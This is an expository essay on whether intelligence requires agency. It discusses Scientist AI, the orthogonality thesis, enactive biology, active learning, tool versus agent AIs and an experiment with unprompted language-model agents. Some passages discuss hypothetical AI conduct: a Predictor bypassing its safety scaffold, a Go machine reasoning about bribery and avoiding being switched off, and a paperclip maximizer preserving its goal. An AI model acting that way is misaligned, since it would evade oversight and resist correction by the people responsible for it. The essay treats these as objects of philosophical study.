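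Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To bypass the scaffold, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If this took twenty particular errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all twenty would be 1 in 10²⁰. Errors in a trained network need not be independent, so the proof relies on assumptions about how far training could favour dangerous Predictors by accident. The result does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

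Much of Scientist AI is still a specification. Bengio and colleagues state what sorting claims from facts must achieve, but give no finished algorithm for it. Their safety theorem also doesn't establish how capable a Predictor could become, which depends on separate assumptions. A Predictor could therefore be perfectly safe but have very little knowledge. So Scientist AI is not yet a counterexample to the practical version of the entanglement thesis.

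Bengio and colleagues may concede something to the view that intelligence requires agency when they write that any agency the system needs, "e.g., for creative thought", belongs in the scaffold. If creative thought does need agency, then the Predictor lacks part of what many people mean by intelligence, and the scaffold that supplies that part is an agent of sorts. They could answer that this agency consists of code that people can read and check. That makes it safer, but the complete system would still combine intelligence with agency.

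Others have mostly treated the design as one part of a larger plan. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as an architectural bet that developers can direct growing capability into explanation instead of open-ended agency. *AI Safety* recommends supplementing the Predictor with partly independent controls, so that safety does not rest on one component. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would use the same kind of world model to design devices and prove them safe enough. Conventional software would check the proofs, because checking a proof is easier than finding one. The proposal depends on Scientist AI being feasible.

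Eric Drexler questioned the need for powerful agents in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He expected the world to have general capabilities at a superintelligent level before anyone could build strongly self-modifying agents, so there would be less reason to want those agents.

### Any goal or no goal

Anyone with a good enough Predictor could turn it into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve some goal and then performs that action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor in this way. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) uses much the same method to defend the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Nick Bostrom set out the thesis in *The Superintelligent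 Will* (2012). His best-known illustration is a superintelligent machine that is told to make paper clips and starts turning the whole world over to the task.

Armstrong argues that if a superintelligent question-answerer is possible, someone with any goal could ask it how to achieve that goal and follow its answer. The person and the question-answerer together would pursue that goal with superhuman intelligence. So anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must also deny that such a question-answerer could exist.

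According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an intelligent agent can have almost any goal. Intelligence might still require having some goal, just as a car can be almost any colour but must have one. The orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't establish the separation thesis, which is that an intelligent system may have no goals at all. A supporter of the entanglement thesis can accept the paper-clip machine, since it is both highly intelligent and an agent.

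Bostrom and Chollet both deny that intelligence brings particular goals with it. Chollet infers that an intelligent machine need not have dangerous goals, while Bostrom infers that it need not have decent ones. Whether a machine will have goals at all is a separate question, and the evidence of unintended goal-directed behaviour in language models favours Bostrom's caution.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument from the orthogonality thesis to disaster uses "intelligence" in two senses. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they distinguish *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding means to a given end, from *general intelligence*, which includes the ability to reflect on one's ends. The thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence. But a machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, so it could also reflect on whether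 its goal was worth pursuing.

They illustrate the point with a machine that plays the board game Go. To be a threat, the machine has to think beyond the board. It has to realize, for example, that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone switches it off. It would be odd if it could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Those who fear such a machine must assume that it has thoughts of the first kind and is never moved by the second.

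In a reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller–Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström argues that this is not odd, because a machine can consider a thought without acting on it. A stamp collector may agree that curing malaria matters more than stamps and still go on collecting. Bostrom's paper gives another reason to expect stable goals. An agent judges a proposed change of goal by its current goals, so a machine that wants paper clips will see that it would make fewer if it stopped wanting them.

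That reasoning assumes that the goal is clear and that the machine won't reconsider it. People have vaguer goals and sometimes abandon them once they understand themselves better. A machine with a general understanding of the world, including itself, might do the same. We can therefore be less confident in predicting its goals, but this doesn't show that intelligence always leads to good ones.

A system can reflect on goals without having any. Asked whether paper clips are worth making if it means destroying the world's forests, a question-answering system could give a thoughtful answer, as a historian can assess Napoleon's ambitions without sharing them. It could not revise its own goals, because it would have none. It therefore seems to fall short of general intelligence if, as in Müller and Cannon's distinction, that includes reflecting on one's own goals. Under another definition, it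 may merely lack an ability it has no use for.

### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi makes the reverse case, that agency can exist without intelligence. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that AI has produced a new form of agency rather than reproducing human intelligence in machines. In his view, systems such as ChatGPT can successfully perform tasks that would require intelligence from a person, although the systems have none. They process text according to statistical patterns without understanding it.

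Floridi's case depends on requiring little for agency and a lot for intelligence. In earlier work with Jeff Sanders, he counted something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so, whether or not it has desires or understanding. Jebari and Lundborg require more. The *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence* quotes them as denying that a robot vacuum cleaner is literally trying to clean a room, because it only follows specific instructions.

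If Floridi is right about ChatGPT, and if Scientist AI one day works, there will be examples of agency without intelligence and of intelligence without agency. These would show that neither requires the other, but the two could still be correlated. Suppose that of 100 systems, 40 have both, 40 have neither, 10 have only intelligence and 10 have only agency. Then 80 per cent of the agents are intelligent, compared with 20 per cent of the non-agents.

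A commenter on the LessWrong essay *GPT as an Intelligence Forklift* agrees that intelligence and agency are different, but thinks the main ways of producing either tend to produce both. Rocks have neither and living creatures have some of each, so the two are correlated across the world. This correlation allows for a few exceptions, but a developer who wanted to build one would need to know why the two usually occur together.

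The examples must also use the same definitions of intelligence and agency, and here Floridi and the supporters of separation conflict. ChatGPT, when it only answers questions, is very close to the question-answering system that might count as intelligent without being an agent, but Floridi counts it as an agent without intelligence. The same chatbot cannot be an example of both under a single pair of definitions.

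## The biological case that only self-maintaining systems are intelligent

Floridi argues that ChatGPT is not intelligent because it processes text without understanding it. Some biologists and philosophers would instead argue that it is not intelligent because nothing can go well or badly for a chatbot, so it has no problems of its own to solve. This is the strongest form of the entanglement thesis because it requires more than pursuing or even setting goals. On this view, an intelligent system must be one that would cease to exist if it stopped working to maintain itself.

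The argument runs as follows:

1. A problem exists only for a system that has something at stake.
2. Only a system that must keep itself going has anything at stake.
3. Intelligence is the ability to deal with one's own problems.
4. So only self-maintaining systems are intelligent.

The people who developed these ideas mostly write about meaning, agency and cognition, and they tend to leave step 3, the most problematic step, unstated.

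### What a torpedo lacks

A target-seeking torpedo senses a ship, steers towards it and corrects its course when the ship turns. The philosopher Hans Jonas asked whether this means it has a purpose. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) takes up his answer that sensing and moving are not enough, because nothing between the two is concerned about the result. A machine exists whether or not it is running, but for an organism, "to be going is its very existence". A robot switched off for a month is still the same robot, whereas a mouse whose metabolism stops for an hour no longer exists as an organism.

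Froese and Ziemke direct this argument at roboticists who hoped that giving AI a body would also give it a point of view. One of them had built a robot with two extra inputs, labelled hunger and thirst. The inputs changed what the robot did, but Froese and Ziemke think that saying the robot wanted to drink is only a metaphor. The label helped the observer, and the robot would have behaved identically if its designer had given the second input a different name.

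They propose two requirements for a system with a perspective of its own. The first is *constitutive autonomy*, which means that the system's processes must produce and sustain one another, and so hold the system together in conditions that tend to break it up. In a cell, the metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane stops the metabolism's ingredients from drifting away. This gives the cell a crude purpose, since anything that doesn't kill it is acceptable.

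The second requirement, *adaptivity*, comes from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose definition Froese and Ziemke quote. An adaptive system can tell whether it is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and it acts to move away from them. Suppose a cell dies if its salt content reaches 5 per cent. If the level rises from 3 to 4 per cent, a merely robust cell does nothing, because 4 per cent isn't fatal, while an adaptive cell registers the rise and starts pumping salt out. The adaptive cell treats the rise as bad even though it isn't yet fatal. Enactive theorists call this evaluation of events *sense-making*, and Froese and Ziemke equate it with cognition. They say that autonomous systems constitute their own "problems to be solved".

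Froese and Ziemke also discuss a rival proposal by Bourgine and Stewart, who would count a robot as cognitive if it roamed a tabletop without stopping or falling off. Froese and Ziemke reply that an experimenter could add a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table. The robot would then stop counting as cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to it. On their account, even a fall that smashed the robot would make no difference to it, because damage matters only to a system that was already working to hold itself together.

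Barandiaran and colleagues state the self-maintenance requirement without mentioning chemistry. They define an agent as a network in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation. The network also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help sustain it. Living things meet this definition, but life isn't necessary under it, because the processes could be patterns of brain activity or even social habits. The case draws its examples from biology, but a machine that kept itself going could also qualify. In later work, Barandiaran describes agents as systems in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. Unlike a ball that settles at the bottom of a bowl, a cell must stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings to remain alive.

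### Whose problem is it?

Theorists agree that cells repair themselves but disagree about whether this gives them purposes. *Living systems* compares enactive theory with the older autopoietic theory, which starts from the same observation about how organisms and their surroundings affect each other but draws different conclusions. The paper argues that these dynamics do not justify the enactive theorists' talk of purposes. A cell survives if it pumps out salt and dies if it doesn't, and this description is complete without adding that the cell ought to survive or cares whether it does.

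Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that their claim does not follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent the resulting theory is. The theory has trouble with people who have a great deal at stake but are not trying to stay alive, such as a parent who runs into a burning house or a hunger striker. Barandiaran and colleagues can account for them because they allow norms that are not directly about survival and belong to self-sustaining psychological or cultural forms of life. But the more kinds of self-sustaining pattern they allow, the harder it becomes to say why a pattern in software could not be one.

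Even if we grant the first two steps, the third does not follow. Barandiaran and colleagues use the example of a kitten warmed by its mother to show that having a need met is different from acting. The kitten needs the warmth, but it is not the agent because its mother does the acting. The example also shows that one system can have a problem while another solves it.

The mother has needs of her own, but an incubator could take her place, working out what each kitten requires and coping with illnesses it has never met before. Only the kittens would then have anything at stake, yet it would be strange to deny that the incubator had solved a problem and shown ability in doing so. Even if problems exist only where somebody has something at stake, that somebody need not be the solver. Step 3 rules the incubator out by defining intelligence as a way of dealing with one's own problems.

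### Picking out what matters

This gap would close if a system with nothing at stake couldn't even work out what the problem was, because then it couldn't solve other people's problems either. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue along these lines in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They distinguish *small worlds*, such as chess, in which someone has already defined every problem, from the *large world* that organisms live in. In the large world, someone who comes home to a flooded kitchen could consider the age of the boiler, last night's frost, the colour of the tiles and the neighbours' holiday plans, but only a few of these facts matter, and nobody has listed which ones.

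What matters also depends on who is asking. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a paramecium and a porpoise both live in water, but the paramecium is so small that it has to drill its way through something like syrup, while the porpoise glides. They call the ability to pick out what matters *relevance realization*, and their argument has roughly these premises:

1. Before an organism can solve a problem, it must pick out the relevant features of its situation.
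2. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might be relevant, and relevant features have no general property in common.
3. Treating the choice of features as a formal problem creates a second problem, how to define that choice, which creates a third, and so on without end.
4. An algorithm works only inside a frame that someone has specified beforehand.
5. So no algorithm can do everything that organisms do when they pick out what is relevant.

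They conclude that agency and cognition are not fundamentally computation. In their view, rules of thumb can't solve the problem of identifying what is relevant, because an organism must already know what is relevant to tell which rule fits. Organisms can identify what is relevant because they have goals, which ultimately come from their need to stay alive. A feature is relevant if it helps or hinders those goals. An algorithm has no goals, so on this account the problem of relevance never arises for it.

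The second premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. No word appears in every spam message, and nobody can list the tricks that spammers will use next year. A spam filter can still follow a fixed rule that counts the words in messages users delete and gives more weight to the frequent ones. The programmer specifies this rule in advance, but the words it picks out depend on which messages users delete while the program runs. An algorithm can therefore produce a result that nobody specified.

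Jaeger and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply. They say that even in unsupervised machine learning, where nobody labels the data, a programmer has provided the frame, if only indirectly. This is true of the filter, which looks only at words and so couldn't use the hour a message was sent, even if that were the best clue. But organisms also start with a frame they didn't choose. People cannot see radio waves and had to build instruments to detect them. A program that can write and run other programs can likewise give itself an input that its designers left out. The argument depends on a limit that holds for every program and for no organism, and premise 4 asserts such a limit without showing that it exists.

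The regress in premise 3 proves too much, because if every choice of frame required an earlier calculation, organisms would never get started either. According to Jaeger and colleagues, simple organisms get started because they inherit habits that countless generations acquired by trial and error. On their account, the regress stops at something the individual organism never worked out. But a trained neural network also starts from settings it never worked out for itself. The regress shows that reasoning has to start from something that was not itself reasoned out, but whatever that is might still run on a computer.

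They compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system of sufficient power leaves some truths unproved. But a limit on our theories of a process does not show that the process isn't a computation. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. So nobody can have a complete general method for predicting what programs do, even though programs are computations. Organisms could be just as unpredictable and still be computing.

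Jaeger and colleagues also rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no algorithm can completely capture a system whose parts all produce one another. If Rosen was right, a perfect simulation of a cell is impossible, but a machine doesn't have to simulate a cell perfectly to be intelligent.

Finally, they accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realization, and deny only that algorithms can capture it completely. A system with nothing at stake can solve other people's problems if its mimicry is good enough to find the burst pipe in one unfamiliar house after another. There may be a point beyond which the mimicry must fail, but the premises don't establish where it is.

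### Adding survival to Chollet's formula

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, neither reject computation nor treat everything as computation. They want biologists to be able to test for agency in the laboratory, and they propose six measures for the purpose. One of them amends Chollet's definition directly. They object that a system can become skilled at a fixed set of tasks without doing anything to preserve itself, and that a system that learned quickly by destroying itself would not be "biologically intelligent". Their measure is *viability-corrected skill acquisition* (VCSA):

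VCSA = V × ΔK / (C_data + C_energy + C_dev + C_time)

ΔK is the gain in competence over a family of tasks. The costs are data, energy, development (growing or building the necessary structure) and time. V is the average viability, from 0 to 1, that the system preserves while it learns. Joules and hours cannot be added together, so a second version of the formula divides each cost by a reference amount and takes a weighted average.

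Suppose two crows learn to crack nuts by dropping them on a road. Each starts by opening 20 per cent of its nuts and ends by opening 80 per cent, a gain of 0.6. Each uses 0.4 of the reference amount for data, 0.6 for energy, 0.5 for development and 0.5 for time, which average 0.5 with equal weights. One crow stays healthy throughout, with a viability of 1.0. The other is injured and underfed for much of the time, and its viability averages 0.4.

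| | Viability | Skill gain | Cost | Gain ÷ cost | VCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy crow | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Injured crow | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.48 |

The healthy crow scores two and a half times as much as the injured one, entirely because of the difference in viability, V. Dividing each crow's score by its V gives 1.2 for both. The correction therefore multiplies an unchanged measure of learning by a measure of how well the animal fared.

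Multiplying the two can produce odd rankings. A third crow, healthy but half as efficient at learning, would score 0.6 and outrank the injured crow. If a hawk caused the injury, the injured crow's lower score reflects bad luck rather than low intelligence. If the crow was hurt because it kept diving into traffic after its nuts, its low viability does reflect a failure to learn, but staying out of traffic is a skill like any other and should be counted in ΔK.

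The terms in the denominator are easier to defend, since Chollet himself suggested energy, time and risk as possible additions to the 2019 formula. But VCSA has no term for generalisation difficulty, the part of Chollet's formula that separates adapting from practising. It counts an improvement on tasks that closely resemble the training as much as an equal improvement on tasks that are nothing like it.

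The correction also does not exclude machines. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that none of their measures is sufficient alone, and that a system could have a high VCSA even if others had defined all its tasks. Engineers could define viability for a robot as keeping its battery charged and its motors cool, and a robot that always did both would then score 1.0.

Their *semantic closure index* is the measure that does count against machines. It is the share of a system's "interpreters", the parts that turn signals into effects, that the system makes or maintains for itself, with more weight given to those that matter more for its survival. If ten such parts are equally important and a cell makes all ten, its index is 1. A robot whose parts are all made in a factory and maintained by technicians scores 0. The difference is real, but the index doesn't measure learning or problem-solving.

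### Aircraft and borrowed goals

How an ability arose doesn't determine what it requires, as the example of feathers showed. An airliner, for instance, flies without looking for food or fleeing predators. Many people find the biological case persuasive because every intelligent thing they knew of until recently was alive, but this doesn't show that intelligence requires self-maintenance.

Enactive theorists can answer that their claim is about how a system is organised now. Froese and Ziemke say that their definition of a living system depends on this organisation, rather than on the system's behaviour or origin. An aircraft flies because flying is a way of moving through the air, but a machine that moved food, however cleverly, would not be hungry. The aircraft example therefore refutes the argument from evolution, but it leaves open whether intelligence is more like flight or more like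 hunger.

If intelligence is like hunger, and only self-maintaining systems can have it, then no present AI system is intelligent, whatever it proves or solves, because none maintains itself in the required sense. This is a serious drawback of the view, since even a program that settled a question mathematicians had failed to answer for a century would have no intelligence at all.

Defenders of the biological account can reply that the program's goal came from people, who chose the question, wanted the answer and could tell what it was worth, while failure would have changed nothing for the program. This seems right about the goal. But mathematicians had the same goal for a hundred years without finding a proof, so the goal alone does not explain the success. It also cannot explain why one program finds the proof when another with the same goal does not. Most people would call that a difference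 in intelligence. Someone who reserves the word for living things will need another word for the ability that differs between the programs, and will still face Chollet's questions about how to define and measure it.

The biological account does better as a theory of animals, since a theory of mice that left out hunger and the fear of cats would predict their behavior very badly. Froese and Ziemke say they mainly want to explain natural minds, and they accept that what AI lacks may not matter to engineers.

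Froese and Ziemke do expect self-maintenance to have one practical benefit for machines, which is greater robustness. An ordinary control system regulates a few quantities, such as the temperature of a room, but does nothing to protect itself, so a thermostat with a frayed wire fails. A system that maintained its own organisation would also maintain the mechanism it uses to do so. Engineers could test the robustness of such a system by damaging it and seeing how well it recovers.

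### A bacterium and a language model

A bacterium, the standard example of a self-maintaining agent, builds and repairs itself, so it has something at stake. Froese and Ziemke hold that sense-making is cognition, which would make the bacterium cognitive. Jaeger and colleagues credit it with relevance realization but not cognition, because they think a cognitive system must be able to have a mistaken model of the world and a bacterium is too simple for that. They add that it cannot learn during its lifetime and that only evolution changes its responses. If so, its skill gain and its VCSA are both zero, however healthy it is, even though the VCSA formula was designed to bring biology into the measurement of intelligence.

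The thesis can allow for self-maintaining systems that aren't intelligent, but the bacterium is a problem for the argument about relevance. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that as it swims towards food, it registers only the rise and fall of a single quantity. It doesn't know where it is. Its rule is roughly to keep going while the concentration rises and otherwise to change direction more often, which a programmer could write in a few lines.

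If following that rule counts as picking out what matters in a large world, then an algorithm can do it too, and a program differs from the organism only in that the food doesn't matter to it. If it doesn't count, then some organisms never solve the problem of relevance, which contradicts Jaeger and colleagues' claim that all organisms do.

A language model run as an agent is the opposite case. If asked why a website has become slow, it may have to decide whether to look at the server logs, the database or last week's code changes, without anyone telling it which matters. But it has nothing at stake on any of these accounts. López-Díaz and Gershenson observe that a language model by itself does not make or maintain its hardware, its power supply or the norms by which it succeeds or fails. The software that runs it as an agent gives it tools but usually doesn't change this. An operator can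 stop it halfway through a task and restart it from saved files a year later.

López-Díaz and Gershenson do not think this rules out artificial agency. A language model could become part of a larger system that repaired and supplied itself, and the whole system would be the agent. As with other tests of agency, the result depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

Imagine two copies of the same model. A laboratory pays to run the first. The second has to earn the money for its own computing, and its operator will delete it if the money runs out. It monitors its balance and takes on more work when the balance falls, which looks much like Di Paolo's adaptivity. Froese and Ziemke could object that the operator imposed this condition from outside, as with the robot on the table. So suppose that the second copy also rents its own servers, repairs its own software and orders replacement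 parts, and that even Froese and Ziemke agree it maintains itself.

Both copies could be given the same unfamiliar fault to find in a power station. If they find it equally fast, from the same information and by the same reasoning, the biological account still implies that only one is intelligent. If the second copy does better, perhaps because maintaining itself has taught it to notice problems it wasn't asked about, then self-maintenance helps a system become intelligent, which is some evidence for the practical version of the entanglement thesis. To find out which happens, the tester would need a measure of intelligence that does not already include self-maintenance.

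## The case that learning well requires choosing what to pursue

A system that has no need to maintain itself might still learn more by having goals. Children learn by poking at things, and scientists learn by deciding which experiment to run next. Someone who accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills and abstractions could still endorse the practical version of the entanglement thesis. If a system acquires those skills and abstractions faster when it directs its own learning, anyone who wants a very intelligent system may have to build one that chooses what to pursue.

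### Ten tests or fifteen hundred

In *active learning* the learner chooses which examples to ask about, while in *passive learning* the examples arrive at random. Suppose a program has gone through 1,024 versions. A programmer introduced a fault in one of them, and every later version has it too. The learner can test any version and wants to find the first one with the fault.

An active learner first tests version 512. If that version is faulty, the fault began in one of versions 1 to 512, and otherwise it began later. Each test halves the possibilities, so ten tests are enough to find where the fault began among 1,024 (2¹⁰) versions.

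A passive learner tests versions drawn at random. To be certain of the answer, it has to test both the first faulty version and the one just before it. Each draw has a 2 in 1,024 chance of being one of these two, so it takes 512 draws on average to get one of them and 1,024 more to get the other, for a total of 1,536. For a 95 per cent chance of having seen both, the learner needs about 3,760 draws. Even if no version came up twice, the average would still be about 683.

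Doubling the number of versions adds one test for the active learner and 1,536 for the passive one. More generally, Wang and Dughmi (2026) explain in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* that the number of examples needed to find a threshold to within an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε for a passive learner, but only to log(1/ε) for an active one. For problems beyond thresholds, Hanneke (2011) proved in *Activized Learning* that when the answers contain no errors, a very wide range of passive learning methods can be turned into active ones that eventually need fewer answers on every non-trivial problem.

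A teacher who knew that the fault began in version 700 could do better still, because showing the learner versions 699 and 700 would be enough to locate the fault. Choosing one's own examples is therefore most valuable when nobody who knows the answer is available to teach. This fits Chollet's formula, in which a good curriculum helps a learner equally no matter who designed it.

### When choosing helps less

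The active learner needs so few tests because it can infer from each result whether hundreds of untested versions have the fault. If the fault instead appeared in one version and vanished in the next, a test of any other version would rule out only the version tested. The active learner would then need about 512 tests on average and the passive learner 1,024, so an advantage of about 150 to 1 would shrink to 2 to 1. The remaining advantage would come entirely from not testing the same version twice. Wang and Dughmi use a similar case to show that some problems stay hard even for a learner that can ask about anything.

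Some problems become easy only if the learner can invent its own questions. Wang and Dughmi describe a learner looking for a straight line that separates two kinds of point on a flat surface. If it can ask only about points on a fixed list, and those points lie along a curve, the line might separate any one of them from the rest, so the learner may have to ask about nearly all of them. If it can ask about any point on the surface, it can search much as the active learner searched the versions. But invented questions may not make sense to whoever has to answer them, as when a learner trying to tell cats from dogs asks about an image halfway between the two.

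Unreliable answers also reduce the active learner's advantage. If each test gives the wrong result one time in ten, all ten results will be right only 35 per cent of the time, and a single mistake sends the search into the wrong half. Testing each version five times and accepting the majority result raises the success rate to about 92 per cent. This takes fifty tests, still far fewer than 1,536. But sometimes answers are little better than chance close to the threshold, where an active learner does most of its testing.

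Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, notes that researchers have mostly found exponential reductions in the number of examples needed in simple problems with favourable noise, and cites a classical result that active learning brings no improvement when noise is high. Zhu's remedy is to let the learner decline to answer doubtful cases, as when a program passes an ambiguous scan to a doctor. Hanneke, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, has since proved that active learning always keeps some advantage in the main term of the formula for the number of examples needed. The size of the advantage depends on how often the best available rule is wrong. If that rule errs in 10 per cent of cases rather than 5, the active learner needs about twice as large a share of the examples a passive learner would need.

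In practice, the gains from choosing can be small. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, trained a network to classify images from three collections. Letting the network choose which images people should label, a method called active learning, improved its results by only 1 to 4 per cent over random selection. Pretraining it on other images, or adding altered copies of the labelled ones, improved results by up to 60 per cent. Active learning still helped a little when combined with these methods.

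Chollet would not count all of that 60 per cent as intelligence, because pretraining gives the network more knowledge before it starts the task. But the result suggests that a developer who wants a skilled system should consider its prior knowledge before considering whether it can choose its own examples.

### Why tools might lose to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agent AIs will beat tool AIs both commercially and in intelligence. A *tool AI* calculates and reports, leaving people to act on the results, while an *agent AI* acts for itself. Gwern treats active learning as one instance of agents' much wider advantage.

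The commercial argument for agents is that people want tasks done, not just good advice on how to do them, and that waiting for human approval is slow. If a person's checks take up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, making the rest instantaneous would only double its speed. This is a good reason to expect companies to build agents, but it offers little evidence about intelligence, since a company might also replace a brilliant adviser with a mediocre employee who gets things done.

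Gwern argues that the methods a system uses to learn to act also help it learn and reason. It can use them to choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to keep calculating, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. A system that learns only from records of experts will have gaps in its knowledge, because experts avoid the stupidest mistakes. For example, a Go program trained on human games may respond badly to a strategy so poor that no human in its training data tried it. A robot arm could hardly learn to grip from a record of random movements, since the record would probably contain no successful grips. The arm has to try its best guess, see what happens and try again.

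Gwern also offers a short proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do everything a tool can, and it can do better when acting would help. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless and look far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. Agents are also harder to build, and training them can take much more computing power.

The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers may not be able to find either. It also assumes that the agent acts only when acting helps with the task. An agent that had chosen a different final goal might act when doing so didn't help, or refuse to help. So the proof supports giving a system more ways to pursue a given goal, but not letting it choose the goal.

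Gwern's idea of an action is also very broad. It includes *attention*, which lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input. Modern language models rely on attention even when they only answer questions. If attention is enough for agency, a system that only answers questions is already an agent, so its success is not evidence for or against the separation thesis.

Route planners raise a similar difficulty. Gwern suggests that Google Maps may be a "secret agent" because it affects traffic, collects data on what drivers do and probably tests changes on its users to increase usage. By Kenton and colleagues' causal test, the whole service, including the company's experiments, could be an agent even if the part that calculates routes would give the same directions whatever drivers did with them.

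### Learning by acting

Chai and Railton make a related case from biology and psychology. They break agency down into seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva has several of these capacities, though it cannot plan. It can swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef. They suggest that even such simple agents could solve some problems of survival, which allowed more capable agents to evolve and solve harder ones.

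They hold that agents learn by testing their expectations in action, but their own examples show that the learner doesn't have to carry out the actions itself. They describe smart glasses that watch someone repair or assemble something, give instructions, and adjust them according to what happens. The wearer does all the physical work, but the system still gets feedback. A question-answering system could learn the same way if its users reported what happened when they acted on its answers.

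Chai and Railton also explain why animals and people change their final goals as well as their plans. Fixed responses take little thought and work well when the same circumstances keep recurring, but they make an agent less able to adapt and explore when circumstances change. However, animals had nobody to give them new goals when the climate changed or the food ran out, whereas a machine's users can give it a new goal if they notice in time that it needs one.

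### Programs that generate their own goals

Some researchers have built systems that choose what to practise. They call these systems *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". Colas and colleagues distinguish them from systems that receive a reward for finding something new or surprising, which can explore without representing any goal.

A goal might be a set of coordinates for a block, a picture of how the scene should look, or a sentence such as "find a red object or a wooden one". The agent in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) draws a goal from a probability distribution at the start of each practice session, tries to achieve it, and scores the result with its own reward function.

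Many of these agents choose goals by *learning progress*, which is how much their success rate on a goal has recently improved. For example, a robot arm might choose among four goals with probabilities proportional to its progress on each.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate | Progress | Chance of practising it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a ball | 98% | 98% | 0 points | 0% |
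| Stack two blocks | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 80% |
| Stack three blocks | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 20% |
| Stack ten blocks | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% |

The arm doesn't practice goals it has already mastered or goals that are still out of reach. As it masters two blocks, its progress on them will slow, and it will spend more time on three. A practical version would also try the other goals occasionally, because otherwise the arm would never detect that ten blocks had become possible.

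Language greatly increases the number of possible goals, so an agent cannot practise every one to measure how fast it is improving. *MAGELLAN* (2025) has a language-model agent predict its learning progress, so that what it learns about one goal helps it judge similar ones. *HERAKLES* (2025) trains high-level and low-level behaviour together to handle increasingly complex goals.

People wrote the rules by which these agents choose. The robot arm picks "stack two blocks", but it did not decide that learning progress was worth having, and in this example it did not write the list it picks from. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a language-model agent that writes its own tasks, but accepts that the agent's goals are always constrained by its design or its instructions, even when an instruction is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

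But a learner can follow a rule it didn't write and still set its own goals. Evolution supplied an infant's curiosity, and the infant still chooses to drop the spoon. How much the rule leaves open matters more than who or what supplied it. The robot arm only decides the order in which to practise four skills, all of which serve the programmer's aim of making it learn quickly, while a language model can come up with goals that nobody listed.

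### Thirty hours on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) tests what a language-model agent does when nobody gives it a task. The researchers ran thirteen copies of a coding assistant running on Claude Opus 4.7, each alone on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The software around the model prompted it to begin, and to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour for thirty hours, the island reset and the assistant started a new session, with only its files carried over from earlier ones.

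The agents built towers, climbed hills and bowled the rock at cubes arranged like pins. One spelled its name in cubes. It also found that throwing the rock hard enough produced new cubes, and compared throws from the ground with throws in mid-air to see which went higher.

Cloos and colleagues then set the agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. The experienced agents generally did better than newcomers to the island. When an agent's notes on a technique were deleted, the agent did worse at the task that needed that technique, and deleting a false belief improved its performance. So the agents had learned something useful from activities that nobody assigned.

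Not all of them chose well. One spent most of its time arranging cubes into pictures, including a butterfly and a sailboat, when a teacher would have told it to climb something. It never got onto a raised platform, and it was the only one whose notes left out the combination of jumping and moving that the others had recorded.

An agent that does better than newcomers hasn't shown that self-chosen activities teach more than assigned ones. To test this, researchers could list everything the agent chose to do and assign the same activities, in the same order, to a fresh copy. If the two did equally well, the activities would explain the improvement, regardless of who chose them. If the original did better, perhaps because it could follow up a surprise as soon as it happened, that would be evidence that choosing helps.

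How far the agents set their own goals is also debatable. Cloos and colleagues gave them a file describing them as curious, easily bored and interested in learning. An agent that bowls because it was told to be curious may be pursuing a goal that someone else supplied. The researchers ran five more agents without this file and with a shorter prompt, but those agents still had the preferences their model acquired in training. A model trained on many stories and descriptions of games might build towers and write its name out of habit, like the model that kept collecting a useless key.

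Still, nobody told the agents to bowl. If a child dropping a spoon counts as goal-setting, the bowling arguably does too. One difference is that the researchers could have replaced "curious" with "tidy" in a few seconds, whereas a parent can't change a child's disposition that way.

### When nobody has fixed the question

Most of the evidence that choosing helps learning comes from systems whose final target was already fixed.

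| Learner | What it chose | Who fixed the final target |
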